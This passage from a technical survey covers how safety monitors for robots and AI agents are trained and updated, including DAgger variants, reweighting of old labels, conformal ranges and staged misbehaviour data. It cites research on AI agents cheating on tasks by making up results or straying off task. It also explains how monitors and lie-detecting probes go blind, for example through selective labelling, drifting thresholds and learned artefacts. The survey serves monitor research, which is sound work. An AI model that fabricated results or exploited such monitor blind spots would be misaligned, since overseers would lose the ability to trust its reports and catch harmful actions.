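|---|---|---|
| Pool them | 21.7% | 300 |
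| Halve their weight with each round | 14.3% | 300, unequally weighted |
| Discard them | 5% | 100 |
| Relabel them by flying the new policy from the 200 old positions | About 5% | 300 |

With an alarm threshold of 20%, the pooled monitor would keep stopping a drone that is now fairly safe. More rounds would slowly correct the estimate, but only if the policy stopped changing.

Discarding old data looks best in this example because the new policy still visits the position often. If it visited only four times, there would be an 81% chance of no crashes, which would make the estimated risk zero. Even one crash would make the estimate at least 25%. Old data are useful when visits are this rare, and down-weighting them is a reasonable compromise, although the age of a round is a rough guide to how much the policy has changed since. Relabelling avoids the compromise but requires a simulator or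 a safe way to repeat the old situations.

Ross and colleagues' results give some evidence about discarding data from old rounds, although their labels did not depend on the policy. One rival method trained each new policy on only the latest policy's states. It was unstable in the Mario game but matched DAgger on handwriting, where the model's choices affected only one part of the next input. This suggests that discarding old rounds is less risky for a passive monitor than for a gating monitor whose refusals determine much of its next input.

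Some monitors get fresh labels automatically. *Monitor and Recover* (Lin and Lee, 2025) describes one that predicts a simulated vehicle's path and warns if the path is likely to break a safety rule. The vehicle's actual path soon shows whether the prediction was right, so the predictor can keep learning during use. This incremental learning raised the monitor's precision. But if an alarm makes the vehicle brake, its path no longer shows whether the prediction was right, as with the stopped drone.

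### SafeDAgger

Zhang and Cho's *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Simulated Driving* (2017) adds a learned monitor to the DAgger loop. The method, SafeDAgger, trains a steering policy for a racing simulator along with a "safety classifier", which predicts whether the policy is about to differ from the expert. The expert is a rule-based driving program with access to the exact positions of the cars. A case counts as unsafe if the policy's steering angle differs from the expert's by more than 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. By this standard, about 22% of the initial training images were unsafe.

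In each round, the policy drives until the classifier predicts that it will deviate from the expert, and then the expert takes over. Only the flagged states are labelled and added to the training data. Engineers retrain the policy on all the data collected so far and then refit the classifier to the new policy.

The label "unsafe" depends on the policy, but pooling causes no error here because the labels can be updated with almost no extra work. The data set stores the expert's steering angle for each image, and software can calculate what the new policy would do with the same image and compare the two. This works because the label concerns a single decision. Software can't calculate from stored images whether the car would have crashed ten seconds later.

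The policy and classifier together completed every test lap even before the first DAgger round. The expert drove 7.1% of the time on empty roads and 10.8% in traffic, and these shares fell as training continued. After three rounds the policy drove perfectly by itself, having improved faster than under DAgger. Another run, in which the classifier predicted differences one second ahead, followed a similar trend.

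Zhang and Cho report that DAgger made up to 39 times as many requests to the expert as SafeDAgger, but this overstates how many requests SafeDAgger saves. DAgger obtained up to 390,000 labels in a round, and the researchers chose 10,000 to 30,000 of them at random for training. If they had chosen the images before asking for labels, DAgger would have needed no more requests than SafeDAgger. SafeDAgger's faster learning is better evidence for the method, since both policies trained on equal amounts of data.

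SafeDAgger has two weaknesses as a way to train a monitor. First, states that the classifier wrongly classifies as safe never get a label, so it has little chance to learn from its misses. Second, the classifier is partly trained on images that the policy has just been trained on. A policy usually makes fewer errors on its training data than elsewhere, so the classifier may learn to classify too many states as safe. Zhang and Cho keep a separate set of images for the classifier, which should reduce this effect, but those images come from the expert's driving and include few of the situations that a poorly performing policy gets into.

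### Human interventions as labels

A driving program can label any number of images, but people find this difficult. Two years later, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues pointed out in *HG-DAgger* that human drivers rely on feeling how the car responds. Under DAgger, the learner has control much of the time, so the human's steering often has no effect and the labels get worse. They suspect this is why DAgger's performance became unstable in later rounds of their simulations.

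This objection hardly applies to reviewers of an agent's commands. A reviewer can read a command and its context the next day and still judge it sensibly, without having controlled the agent. The original form of DAgger may therefore suit monitors of software agents better than it suits human-trained robots. Developers may still prefer to train monitors on interventions, because interventions protect the system during training and also produce labels.

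In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), a person watches the learner drive and takes over when the situation looks unsafe. Only the person's driving enters the training data. The policy consists of several neural networks, and the amount by which they disagree is called its doubt. Software records the doubt at each takeover. After training, the average of the last quarter of these values becomes an alarm threshold.

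Kelly and colleagues train the policy on the human's steering from all rounds, but they set the threshold using only the last quarter of the takeovers, because the earlier ones involved less experienced versions of the policy. This fits the distinction between the two kinds of label, since the policy's uncertainty depends on which version is driving and the right steering angle doesn't.

In simulation, the trained policy had 12 times as many collisions per metre, and 20 times as many road departures, when it started from states above the threshold than when it started from states below it. In a test on a real car with simulated obstacles, it had no collisions or road departures. A DAgger policy had one of each, and a cloned policy had one collision and six departures. The researchers warn that they did too little driving on the real car to draw firm conclusions. They left using the threshold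 as an automatic alarm to future work.

The threshold might be too high for that purpose. If doubt at takeover is spread evenly around its average, about half of the human's takeovers happened below the threshold, before an automatic alarm would have sounded. However, in 40 random layouts, the learned threshold was close to the best possible value for telling free road from obstacles and the roadside.

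In *Fighting Failures with FIRE*, Ablett, Marić and Kelly (2020) used a monitor to signal when a person should check the robot. They trained a classifier to distinguish the expert's actions from the policy's, assuming that a policy close to failing acts less like an expert. If the classifier rates a simulated robot arm's actions as more like the policy's than the expert's for a certain number of steps in a row, the arm stops and a person decides whether it was about to fail. If it was, the person corrects it by remote control. The next policy, trained on these corrections, succeeded in more than 80% of attempts at each of three tasks after at most 50 minutes of operation.

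The monitor itself was less successful. In most of the tests it predicted failure better than chance, but it was unclear whether more data improved it. One possible reason is that its training data label everything the policy did "non-expert", including successful attempts, and mix the latest policy's actions with those of earlier versions. As the policy learns to act like the expert, this label becomes a weaker sign of failure. The alarms could also be very late. In the hardest task, predictions were right more often than wrong only after 50 suspicious steps in a row, or five seconds of an eight-second attempt.

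### Learning from successive deployments

*Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (Liu, Dass and colleagues, 2023) uses human interventions to label the monitor's training data. The moments just before a person takes over are labelled "failure", so the robot can produce failure examples without breaking anything. The person's corrections form a second class, and everything else the robot does is labelled "normal". Human corrections often begin in states that look like failures, and separating them from failures made the classifier more accurate.

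The monitor also contains a model that predicts how the scene will change. At each step, it simulates 200 possible ten-step futures and estimates the risk of failure in each. It calls the human if at least five of the last ten states looked dangerous, or if the predicted scenes are too different from the original demonstrations.

A person watches the entire first round to provide the initial labels. In later rounds, the person watches only when called. After every round, the researchers retrain the policy and the monitor on the data from all rounds so far.

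By the third round, the robot and human together succeeded in 100% and 98.7% of attempts at two simulated tasks, and in 92.5% and 82.9% at two tasks with a real arm. An earlier method with the same number of interventions reached 88.1%, 77.5%, 57.5% and 70.0% on the same tasks. These figures include the human's help, so they reflect both the robot's skill and the value of calling for help at the right time. In this comparison, the new method also had a human watching throughout its first round.

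In a separate test, Liu and colleagues had a person watch throughout and compared the person's interventions with the monitor's alarms. They divided the time both had marked as failure by the time either had marked. The result was between 0.21 and 0.32 for the four tasks, compared with at most 0.20 for the rival monitors. If the person and the monitor marked equal amounts of time, the monitor flagged only a third to a half of the moments the person considered dangerous.

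Pooling could be part of the problem, because a state that led someone to stop the first policy remains labelled "failure" even if the third policy can handle it. Liu and colleagues tested what each of the two alarm conditions contributes, but they did not test the monitor without data from the earlier rounds.

### How people distort intervention labels

People usually step in late. Suppose a robot's grip starts to slip and the person takes control 1.5 seconds later. If software labels only the last second before the takeover as "failure", the first half-second of slipping counts as normal. A monitor that learns these labels perfectly will warn half a second too late, which leaves no margin for a drone that needs half a second to stop. Labelling a longer period would fix this case, but would mislabel safe moments as failure whenever the person reacted quickly.

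Human operators also step in inconsistently. A nervous operator stops a robot that a more patient one would let continue, and the same operator may become less cautious as the robot improves. Liu and colleagues used only one person per task, so their monitors learned that person's tolerance for risk, and they acknowledge that other people might give different results. With software agents, people may hardly intervene at all, like the many Anthropic testers who approved a dangerous command.

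The most serious distortion arises when the monitor decides when people watch. Liu and colleagues' method, as they describe it, counts any moment without an intervention as normal, even if nobody was watching. This is the selective-labels problem, and a fully watched first round only delays it. In the running example, suppose that the agent takes the same 100 harmful actions in each of three rounds. People watch the whole first round and label all 100 correctly. In each later round, the monitor calls a human for only 60 of them, and the other 40 are labelled "normal". After three rounds, the data contain 120 harmful actions of the kind that the monitor misses, 80 of them with the wrong label. A monitor that learns these data perfectly would assign such actions a risk of 33%, and with a threshold of 50% it would let them all through.

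Corrections to an alarm threshold can be biased in the same way. Ablett and colleagues adjust the threshold, which is the number of suspicious steps needed to trigger an alarm. Each false alarm raises it by 1, and each failure that the human catches without an alarm lowers it by 3. If someone is always watching, the threshold settles at a level that gives about three false alarms for each missed failure. If people look only when the alarm sounds, they never report a missed failure, so nothing lowers the threshold and each false alarm raises it until the monitor is almost silent.

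Having people watch a random share of sessions in full in every round prevents both problems, provided engineers don't count unwatched moments as normal. The observers would still react late and disagree with each other, so for an agent's commands it is better to have a reviewer label the session log afterwards.

### VeriFine

*Scaling Verification for Self-Improvement in Embodied Reasoning* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes VeriFine, a system from October 2026 that NVIDIA developed with several universities. VeriFine uses human help only when its evaluator seems to be limiting the policy. The policy takes a traffic scene as input and produces a short explanation of what to do and a planned path. A judge answers five yes-or-no questions, such as whether the action is safe and whether the explanation refers to things that are in the scene. The answers produce a score that serves as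 the training reward and helps select training scenes.

The judge has two versions. The first is a large language model, Claude Opus 5, which applies a written list of criteria but takes about 21 seconds per case. The second is a small model trained on 35,000 of the first version's verdicts. It takes 0.07 seconds per case, which is fast enough for reinforcement learning.

To notice when the judge is falling behind, VeriFine tests the policy every 150 training steps on a fixed set of 2,134 scenes. A second judge, which never changes, compares the policy's explanations with ones that people have checked. The software looks for two signs of trouble: little improvement over the last four tests, and a gap between the change in the reward and the change in the fixed judge's score. It then does the following:

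1. The newest policy produces new explanations, and the software selects cases where the judge is uncertain or inconsistent, or where a mistake would matter most. It keeps good explanations as well as bad ones.
2. Human experts score these cases, which join those from earlier rounds.
3. An AI agent proposes changes to the written criteria. It adopts a change if agreement with the human scores improves on the new cases and doesn't fall substantially on the old ones.
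4. When progress stops, the experts look at the remaining disagreements. They can correct the judge, clarify a criterion or revise their own scores.
5. The revised large judge labels examples for a new small one, which guides the next round of policy training.

Like DAgger, VeriFine runs the newest policy and keeps all earlier cases, but it selects which cases to label instead of labelling them all. Cases from different policies can be pooled because whether an explanation matches the scene doesn't depend on which policy wrote it. But clarifying a criterion can change the right score for an old case, so the experts sometimes have to relabel cases.

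The system needs very few human labels. The experts scored 612 cases for calibration over the whole driving experiment, while each round of policy training used about 1.4 million scores from the small judge (2,700 steps of 512 outputs each).

The first small judge had a correlation of 0.72 with human scores on the first round's test cases, but only 0.07 on cases from the second round, which an improved policy had produced. After revision it rose to 0.74, and the final judge reached 0.82 on both sets combined. A separate group of people had scored the test cases without seeing the judge's verdicts, so the improvement can't have come from experts gradually coming to agree with the judge.

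The fall to 0.07 can't be attributed to policy training alone, because the second set concentrated on difficult scenes and on cases where the judge disagreed with people or was near the limit of its ability. A judge will do badly on cases chosen this way. Zhou and colleagues do not report how well the first judge did on a random sample of the new policy's output, which an operator would need to know to decide when to retrain.

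There is better evidence that the revisions helped. In one series of experiments, the researchers chose the training scenes at random and started each policy from the same initial model, so that only the judge changed:

| Judge used as the reward | Policy's score from the fixed judge |
|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 60.6 |
| First version | 58.7 |
| Second version | 65.3 |
| Third version | 68.5 |

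Training against the first judge made the policy slightly worse, while training against the third improved it by eight points. When the judge also selected the scenes, the final score was 71.6. The fixed judge isn't fully independent, because it was trained on scores from three language models, including a version of Claude, that applied similar criteria. After training, the planned paths were on average 2.12 metres from the path a human driver took, compared with 2.14 metres before, so most of the measured improvement was in the explanations.

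VeriFine's trigger depends on average scores over a fixed set of scenes. A new kind of mistake would barely change the average if it affected one scene in a thousand, and wouldn't change it if it never occurred in those scenes. The policy could then keep training on the judge's errors without the trigger calling anyone. Zhou and colleagues propose updating the scenes as the policy changes, while keeping a separate fixed set for comparing results over time.

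## Can old labels be reweighted instead of collecting new ones?

Interactive retraining needs reviewers in every round, and reviewers are slow and expensive. Engineers can instead keep the labels from earlier policies and change how much each one counts, as they do for ordinary covariate shift. Cases that the current policy produces more often than the old one get more weight. For a monitor, this works if:

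- the old data contain everything the new policy does;
- engineers know the density ratio for each old case, or can estimate it;
- the old labels are still correct.

Logs of an agent that ran without a gating monitor lack the necessary coverage, because they contain no second attempts after a refusal.

The density ratio is easiest to compute when the system is a language model, because the model assigns a probability to every output. The probability of a session also depends on how the environment responded to each command, but those responses are equally likely under both policies, so they cancel out of the ratio and leave only the probabilities of the agent's commands. If a new monitor has changed which commands go through, its verdicts don't cancel, so engineers have to include them in the ratio.

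If the label is whether a drone will crash from a certain position, we can correct it for a new policy by weighting the flights according to the actions the drone took, but not by weighting the images. Suppose the old policy turned left half the time and right half the time, and crashed after 75% of left turns and 5% of right turns. If the new policy always turns right, each old flight that turned right gets a weight of 2 and each that turned left gets 0. This gives the correct crash rate of 5%. But one decision has made half of the flights useless, and if ten such decisions have to match, only about one flight in 1,000 remains.

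### How much information is left?

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted labels that would give an equally precise average. For weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the usual formula is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Suppose reviewers have labelled 1,000 of an agent's actions, of which 990 were file edits and 10 were network commands. The agent then moves to a job in which 50.5% of its actions are network commands. Each file edit gets a weight of 0.5 and each network command a weight of 50.5. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 25,750, so the effective sample size is $1{,}000^2/25{,}750$, or about 39.

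Ten labels now carry half of the total weight, so an error in one of them would shift the estimated share of harmful actions by five percentage points. At five minutes per case, a reviewer could label 39 random actions from the new job in a little over three hours and get about the same precision. Labelling 90 more network commands would help more, raising the effective sample size to about 357.

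In this example the ratio is known exactly. When it isn't, engineers can train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. With equal numbers of each, a case that the classifier rates 80% likely to be new gets a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4. At 99% the weight is 99, and at 99.5% it is 199, so an error of half a percentage point there can double the weight. Fannjiang and Listgarten (2023), in *Is novelty predictable?*, a review of machine learning for protein design, warn that such estimates become less stable as the two distributions move apart. They also point out that in design problems, engineers can generate as many new inputs as they need to estimate the ratio. The same is true of a language model's answers, as long as nobody has to label them.

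A common compromise is to temper the weights by raising them to a power between 0 and 1. This makes the estimate more stable but corrects less of the shift:

| Power | Effective sample size | Share of the weight on network commands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (full correction) | 39 | 50.5% |
| 0.5 | 595 | 9.2% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1.0% |

The last row is almost the same as using no weights at all.

### Reweighting a reward model

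*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* applies importance weighting to language models. With unlimited labels, a reward model converges to the one with the lowest loss on answers from the initial policy, $\pi_1$. But once training has changed the policy to $\pi_i$, developers need the reward model with the lowest loss on $\pi_i$'s answers. The researchers call the standard process inconsistent because these two reward models can differ even with unlimited labels, so training may never reach the best policy. This argument applies only if the reward model is misspecified.

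Let $a_w$ be the answer that people preferred for prompt $s$, let $a_l$ be the other answer, and let $\ell(\theta)$ be the reward model's loss on the pair. The corrected loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_1}\left[\frac{\pi_i(a_w \mid s)\,\pi_i(a_l \mid s)}{\pi_1(a_w \mid s)\,\pi_1(a_l \mid s)}\;\ell(\theta)\right].$$

If the current policy is three times as likely as the initial one to give the first answer and half as likely to give the second, the pair gets a weight of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The probability that people prefer one answer to the other cancels out of the weight because it doesn't depend on which policy produced the answers.

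A language model gives every possible answer a probability above zero, so the ratio always exists. But an answer with a one-in-a-billion chance is unlikely to be among the experiment's 278,496 training pairs, which would leave no label to reweight.

The researchers also prove a limit on the error of the corrected model. Let $\tilde\theta$ be the reward model trained on $N$ weighted pairs and $\theta^*$ the best one in its class for the current policy. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

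$$\mathcal{L}(\tilde\theta) - \mathcal{L}(\theta^*) \le 4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N + W C \sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}},$$

where $W$ is the largest possible weight and $C$ the largest possible loss on a pair. $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how easily the model class can fit random noise, and it shrinks as $N$ grows. The whole bound is proportional to $W$, so a weight limit ten times as high takes about 100 times as many labels to offset. With the experiment's 278,496 pairs, $C = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the second term is 0.005 if the largest weight is 1, but 5 if it is 1,000. Random guessing has a loss of only 0.69, so the bound is then useless.

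Weights for text easily get that large because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the short pieces of text that the model writes one at a time. If training makes each token of a 100-token answer 5% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 130 times as likely. A pair of such answers has a weight of about 17,000, because the two ratios are multiplied.

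In the experiments, the researchers retrained the reward model after every 100,000 training samples, always on the original labelled pairs. A gold reward model, used in place of people, labelled the training pairs and later judged how often the trained policy's answers beat the reference answers:

| Model and task | Standard training | Corrected, three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summarisation | 62.9% | 73.6% |
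| Pythia 2.8B, summarisation | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summarisation | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summarisation | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, chatbot | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chatbot | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row is an average of three runs, and the others are single runs. Standard training used PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, except for the 6.9B model, which was trained with a related algorithm. In a summarisation test where the language model GPT-4.1 nano did the labelling and judging instead, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The method needed no new labels and took 19% more computing time (653 minutes instead of 549).

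### What caused the gain?

The corrected method changes more than the reward model. It measures the KL penalty from the policy at the end of the previous stage instead of from the starting policy, so the policy can move further from the start. The researchers also reset PPO's value function at each stage. They tested these changes separately on Pythia 1B, with one run each:

| Method | Win rate |
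|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with resets | 60.0% |
| PPO with the moving KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference without changing the reward model accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained. Weakening the KL penalty in PPO also helped, but less than the full method. The remaining 4.2 points could be partly due to chance, since the standard deviation between runs was about two to three points in the main experiment.

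The weights themselves were almost uniform. With $p_i$ and $p_1$ as the probabilities of a pair under the current and initial policies, the appendix gives the formula

$$w = \left(\frac{p_i}{0.9\,p_1 + 0.1\,p_i}\right)^{0.001}.$$

The fraction can't exceed 10, so however much more likely a pair has become, its weight can't exceed $10^{0.001}$, or about 1.002. To lose a tenth of its weight, a pair has to become roughly $10^{46}$ times less likely. That is possible with long answers, because it takes an average factor of only about 2.9 per token over 100 tokens. The weights may therefore have slightly discounted pairs that the policy had moved far away from. The appendix compares the power of 0.001 to taking the geometric mean of the ratios over an answer's 106 tokens, but a geometric mean would require a power of about 0.009.

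Stronger weights made no clear difference. Without the cap, powers of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, compared with 64.4% for PPO (again from single runs). If the weights caused the gain, one might expect the win rate to show some trend across a thirtyfold change in the power.

The language-model experiments don't include a control in which the reward model is retrained in the same stages with equal weights. Retraining alone could help, because a second reward model has somewhat different accidental errors and the policy has only learned to exploit the first one's. The experiments are therefore good evidence for training in stages with a moving reference, but weak evidence for importance weighting. The error bound doesn't apply to them, because it assumes the full weights.

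The researchers did use the full weights in a small demonstration, where each action was a pair of numbers and the reward model had only four hidden units. Three rounds brought the policy close to the best possible one, while standard training stalled. A reward model this small can't represent the true reward everywhere, so it matters which region it fits best, as the theory predicts.

### Using a simulator to find the new states

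For a robot, the ratio depends on which states the new policy reaches, and nobody knows these until the policy exists. ALICE (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts), a family of methods by Spencer and colleagues, uses a simulator to find them:

1. Engineers start with any policy, usually one cloned from the expert's recorded demonstrations.
2. They run it in the simulator and record the states it reaches. Nobody labels these states.
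3. They estimate how much more often each of the expert's recorded states occurs under the new policy.
4. They weight the expert's recorded actions by this ratio, combine the result with the losses from earlier rounds, train the next policy and return to step 2.
5. After the last round, they keep the policy that does best in validation.

ALICE relies on the expert's old labels from these states, whereas DAgger collects new ones. ALICE therefore only works in the Goldilocks regime, where the expert has visited all of these states.

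The guarantee is

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + Tu(\varepsilon + \gamma),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is now the weighted error rate and $\gamma$ is the average error in the estimated ratio. (The printed condition would let overestimates and underestimates cancel, but the argument needs the average size of the error.) Take the earlier session of 100 steps with $u = 1$, where ordinary cloning had a bound of 0.5. If ALICE reaches a weighted error rate of 0.001 and the ratio is exact, the bound falls to 0.1. An average ratio error of just 0.004 brings it back to 0.5. Spencer and colleagues say that in practice they often temper the ratio, choosing the power by validation.

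One variant avoids ratios by training the learner so that the states it reaches next resemble the expert's next states. This works only if the learner can recover from any situation in a single step, which an agent that has deleted the only backup, for example, can't do.

The main experiments can't show how much ALICE helps, because they all fell into the easy regime. Engineers could adapt the method to a monitor by running the current agent with the new monitor in a copy of its environment and using the resulting commands to reweight reviewers' old verdicts.

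### Adapting to unlabelled outputs

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, also use unlabelled new cases, but without calculating weights. Their method, DIAL, changes how the reward model represents answers, so that old and new answers have similar representations. One output of the model is the usual reward, trained on the old labelled pairs, and the other is a critic, trained to distinguish old answers from new ones. The rest of the network learns representations that make this distinction as hard as possible for the critic while still predicting the old preferences.

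The critic estimates the Wasserstein distance, which the theory of performative prediction also uses to measure the sensitivity of the data. Unlike a density ratio, this distance is meaningful even when the old and new answers don't overlap.

Most of the tests concern transfer between kinds of text. With preference labels in English only, DIAL correctly ranked 68% of answer pairs from a legal-advice forum translated into Korean. Ordinary training reached 60% and a model trained on Korean labels reached 69%, so labels from the new task added little. They made a much larger difference in the move from short fragments of arguments to whole student essays. There, DIAL's scores had a rank correlation of 0.56 with human grades, compared with 0.51 for ordinary training and 0.86 for a model trained on graded essays.

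Wu and Choudhury tested a changing policy directly by training a language model to decide when to comply with a request that might be harmful and when to refuse. After each pass of PPO, they sampled answers from the updated policy and adapted the reward model to them. Over three runs, the policy improved faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out prompts. The data set was small and each prompt had a clear right answer, so it's uncertain whether the result would hold for more subjective preferences.

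DIAL can also align the wrong things. Wu and Choudhury give the example of a model that learns to classify fruit as belonging and vegetables as the exception, and then has to do the reverse. The model could match old fruit with new vegetables and fit the old labels perfectly without learning what "exception" means.

A monitor would have similar trouble if the share of harmful actions differed between the old and new data. Suppose half of the old labelled actions are harmful but only 1% of the new ones are. If the monitor classifies the old actions perfectly and can no longer tell the two sets apart, it must flag half of the new actions, so at least 49% of the new actions would be false alarms. When a policy improves, a larger share of its answers is good, which causes the same problem for a reward model. Engineers could reduce the problem by choosing old examples with the same share of harm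 as the new log, but finding that share requires labels.

### Error ranges instead of a corrected model

Conformal prediction leaves the model as it is and puts a range around each prediction. Fannjiang and colleagues extend it to feedback covariate shift, where a model trained on the data helps to choose the next inputs. To find a 90% range for a new protein's brightness, their method works as follows:

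1. It picks a possible value for the brightness and temporarily adds the protein to the data with that value as its label.
2. For every case, including the new one, it trains a model on all the others and measures how far the model's prediction is from the label.
3. It weights each of these errors by a density ratio. For each case, the ratio uses the inputs that would have been chosen if the other cases had been the training set.
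4. The possible value stays in the range unless its error is above the 90th percentile of the weighted errors.
5. It repeats this for every possible value.

Ranges built this way contain the true label at least 90% of the time, for any number of training cases and any kind of model. The method requires knowing the input distributions in training and in use, and the relation between input and label must be the same in both. Protein engineers often know both distributions, since they usually created the training library themselves. The experiments selected new proteins with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda\mu(x)}$, where $\mu(x)$ is a protein's predicted brightness and $\lambda$ sets how strongly selection favours bright predictions. This has the same form as the formula for a policy trained against a reward model with a KL penalty.

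The ranges widen as the shift grows because the new case's own error counts towards the percentile. In the example with 1,000 labelled actions, a new network command has a weight of 50.5 out of a total of 1,050.5, or 4.8%. A 99% range can exclude a label only if the new case's error would fall within the top 1% of the weight. The new case alone exceeds that 1%, so the range contains every possible label. A 90% range can still be informative. With equal weights, the new case would make up only 0.1% of the total, and even the 99% range could exclude some labels.

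For a monitor that classifies actions as "harmful" or "harmless", the range is a set of one or both labels. A set with both is a good reason to send the action to a reviewer.

The full method would be impractical for a large monitor. With 1,000 cases and 100 possible labels, it requires training about 100,000 models, unless the model is simple enough for a mathematical shortcut. Fannjiang and colleagues also describe a version that trains only one model and keeps some labelled cases out of training. Those cases had no influence on the model, so they are independent of the inputs it helps to choose, and the ordinary weights for covariate shift are enough. The drawback is that engineers can't use those labels for training.

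The guarantee, like accuracy, is an average over all cases, so sets that never contained "harmful" could still meet it. Fannjiang and Listgarten therefore doubt that these ranges suit decisions about individual proteins, and recommend them instead for choosing between design methods. By the same reasoning, a developer could use them to decide how far to optimise a policy before the reward model's scores become too uncertain.

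### Repeated rounds

Reweighting gets harder with each stage if all the labels come from the first policy. In a single run on Pythia 1B, the corrected reward model's win rate still rose from 71.7% with three stages to 74.4% with four and 74.9% with five. But the weights were nearly uniform, so this is weak evidence that reweighting can keep old labels usable for that many stages.

The guarantee for conformal prediction covers a single step from a training set to new inputs. By the second round, the labelled data include cases that the first model helped to choose, so they are no longer independent draws from one distribution. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) covers repeated retraining, but only after the retraining has converged, and with a gating monitor it may never converge.

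A modest number of new labels makes reweighting much more reliable. If 90% of the labelled cases come from the old policy and 10% from the current one, the correct weight is

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{0.9\,p_{\text{old}}(x) + 0.1\,p_{\text{new}}(x)},$$

which can never be more than 10. This is the fraction from the reward-model experiments, but here it's exact and needs no tempering, because the data really are such a mixture. In the example with network commands, 900 old labels have an effective sample size of about 35, and 100 new ones count as 100. Together they are worth about 220, because the new labels include the network commands that the old log lacked.

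New labels can also show whether the old ones are still correct. Suppose reviewers find that 20% of the new network commands are harmful, but only 5% of similar commands in a large old log were. A change in how often each command occurs probably doesn't fully explain the difference. Engineers should then look for something that the monitor's input leaves out, and stop relying on the old labels for those commands until they find it.

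## Can staged examples replace real misbehaviour?

Staged examples can replace much of the real misbehaviour in a monitor's training data, but not in the test of whether the monitor works. These are cases of misbehaviour that somebody prompted, wrote or simulated. Engineers need them when the log contains too little real misbehaviour to reweight.

Real cases can be rare. For *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), researchers wanted examples of AI agents cheating on research tasks, for instance by making up results, but the agents rarely cheated when their instructions forbade it. After screening logs with a language model and checking the candidates by hand, the researchers had 41 sessions with real cheating. They made another 128 by inserting cheating commands into logs and editing the later output to match. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) reports only 158 actions in existing test runs where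 an agent operating a computer had strayed from its task without any outside attack, and only a sixth of these were harmful.

Developers can stage misbehaviour by telling the monitored system to misbehave, having another model write the misbehaviour, or producing it in a simulator. All these methods can leave signs of staging in the examples, and a monitor may learn to recognise those signs instead of the misbehaviour.

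### When the source gives away the label

Suppose engineers take 1,000 harmless commands from an agent's log and have another language model write 1,000 harmful ones:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| From the agent's log | 0 | 1,000 |
| Written by another model | 1,000 | 0 |

The writing model always writes full file paths, and the agent almost never does. A monitor that flags every command with a full path will classify nearly all of these examples correctly, including any the engineers hold out for testing. In use, every command comes from the agent, so the monitor will miss almost all harmful commands.

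The full path is a source artefact, a feature that predicts the label only because the two classes came from different sources. Reweighting can't remove it here, because the data contain no harmful commands from the agent to upweight.

### Evidence from activation probes

Much of the evidence on staged examples comes from activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal states. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A simple probe averages the activations from one layer and calculates

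$$p = \sigma\!\left(w^\top \bar a + b\right), \qquad \bar a = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} a_s,$$

where $a_s$ is the list for token $s$, $S$ is the number of tokens, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$. The watched model has already computed the activations, so the probe costs very little to run.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise harmful prompts, using harmful examples from one public collection and harmless ones from another. The probes' accuracy was at least 98.8% on held-out prompts from the same collections, but between 0% and 43% on harmful prompts from two other collections.

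To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers replaced the harmful content of the prompts but kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63–92% of these harmless prompts, but at most 17% after a language model had rephrased them. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was more than 95% accurate on most of the original data sets. This shows that a classifier could separate the two classes without recognising harm, though it doesn't prove that the probes relied on the same words.

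Matching the topics of the examples is not enough if the instructions still differ. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had language models answer factual questions both as ordinary assistants and in roles such as a flat-earther. The true answers all came from the assistant and the false ones from the roles, so the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) revealed whether an answer was true. The researchers then placed the true and false answers after the same role prompt. The table gives the AUROC of four probes on Llama 3.3 70B. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random true answer above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

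| Probe's training data | Different prompts | Same prompt | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same true statements after an order to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| The model's reply when asked whether it had just lied | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| True and false answers in identical contexts | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Factual statements, plus questions with an order to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

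In the first row, the two classes contained identical statements, so the probe could learn only from the instruction. The third probe was trained with matched contexts, and its performance barely dropped when the prompt changed. But it failed the obedience test, where the correct answer broke a formatting rule and the wrong one followed it. This is probably because models usually obey their instructions when they tell the truth, so a probe can detect obedience instead of truth.

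The researchers trained the last probe themselves, partly on cases in which obeying meant giving a false answer, so its perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising. Its results with the role prompts are better evidence, although the same-prompt test also makes the true answer disobedient and unlikely. On a different model, another probe passed all the tests for known artefacts but scored only 0.17 on the same-prompt test, so there are probably other artefacts that nobody has identified.

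### When synthetic training data work

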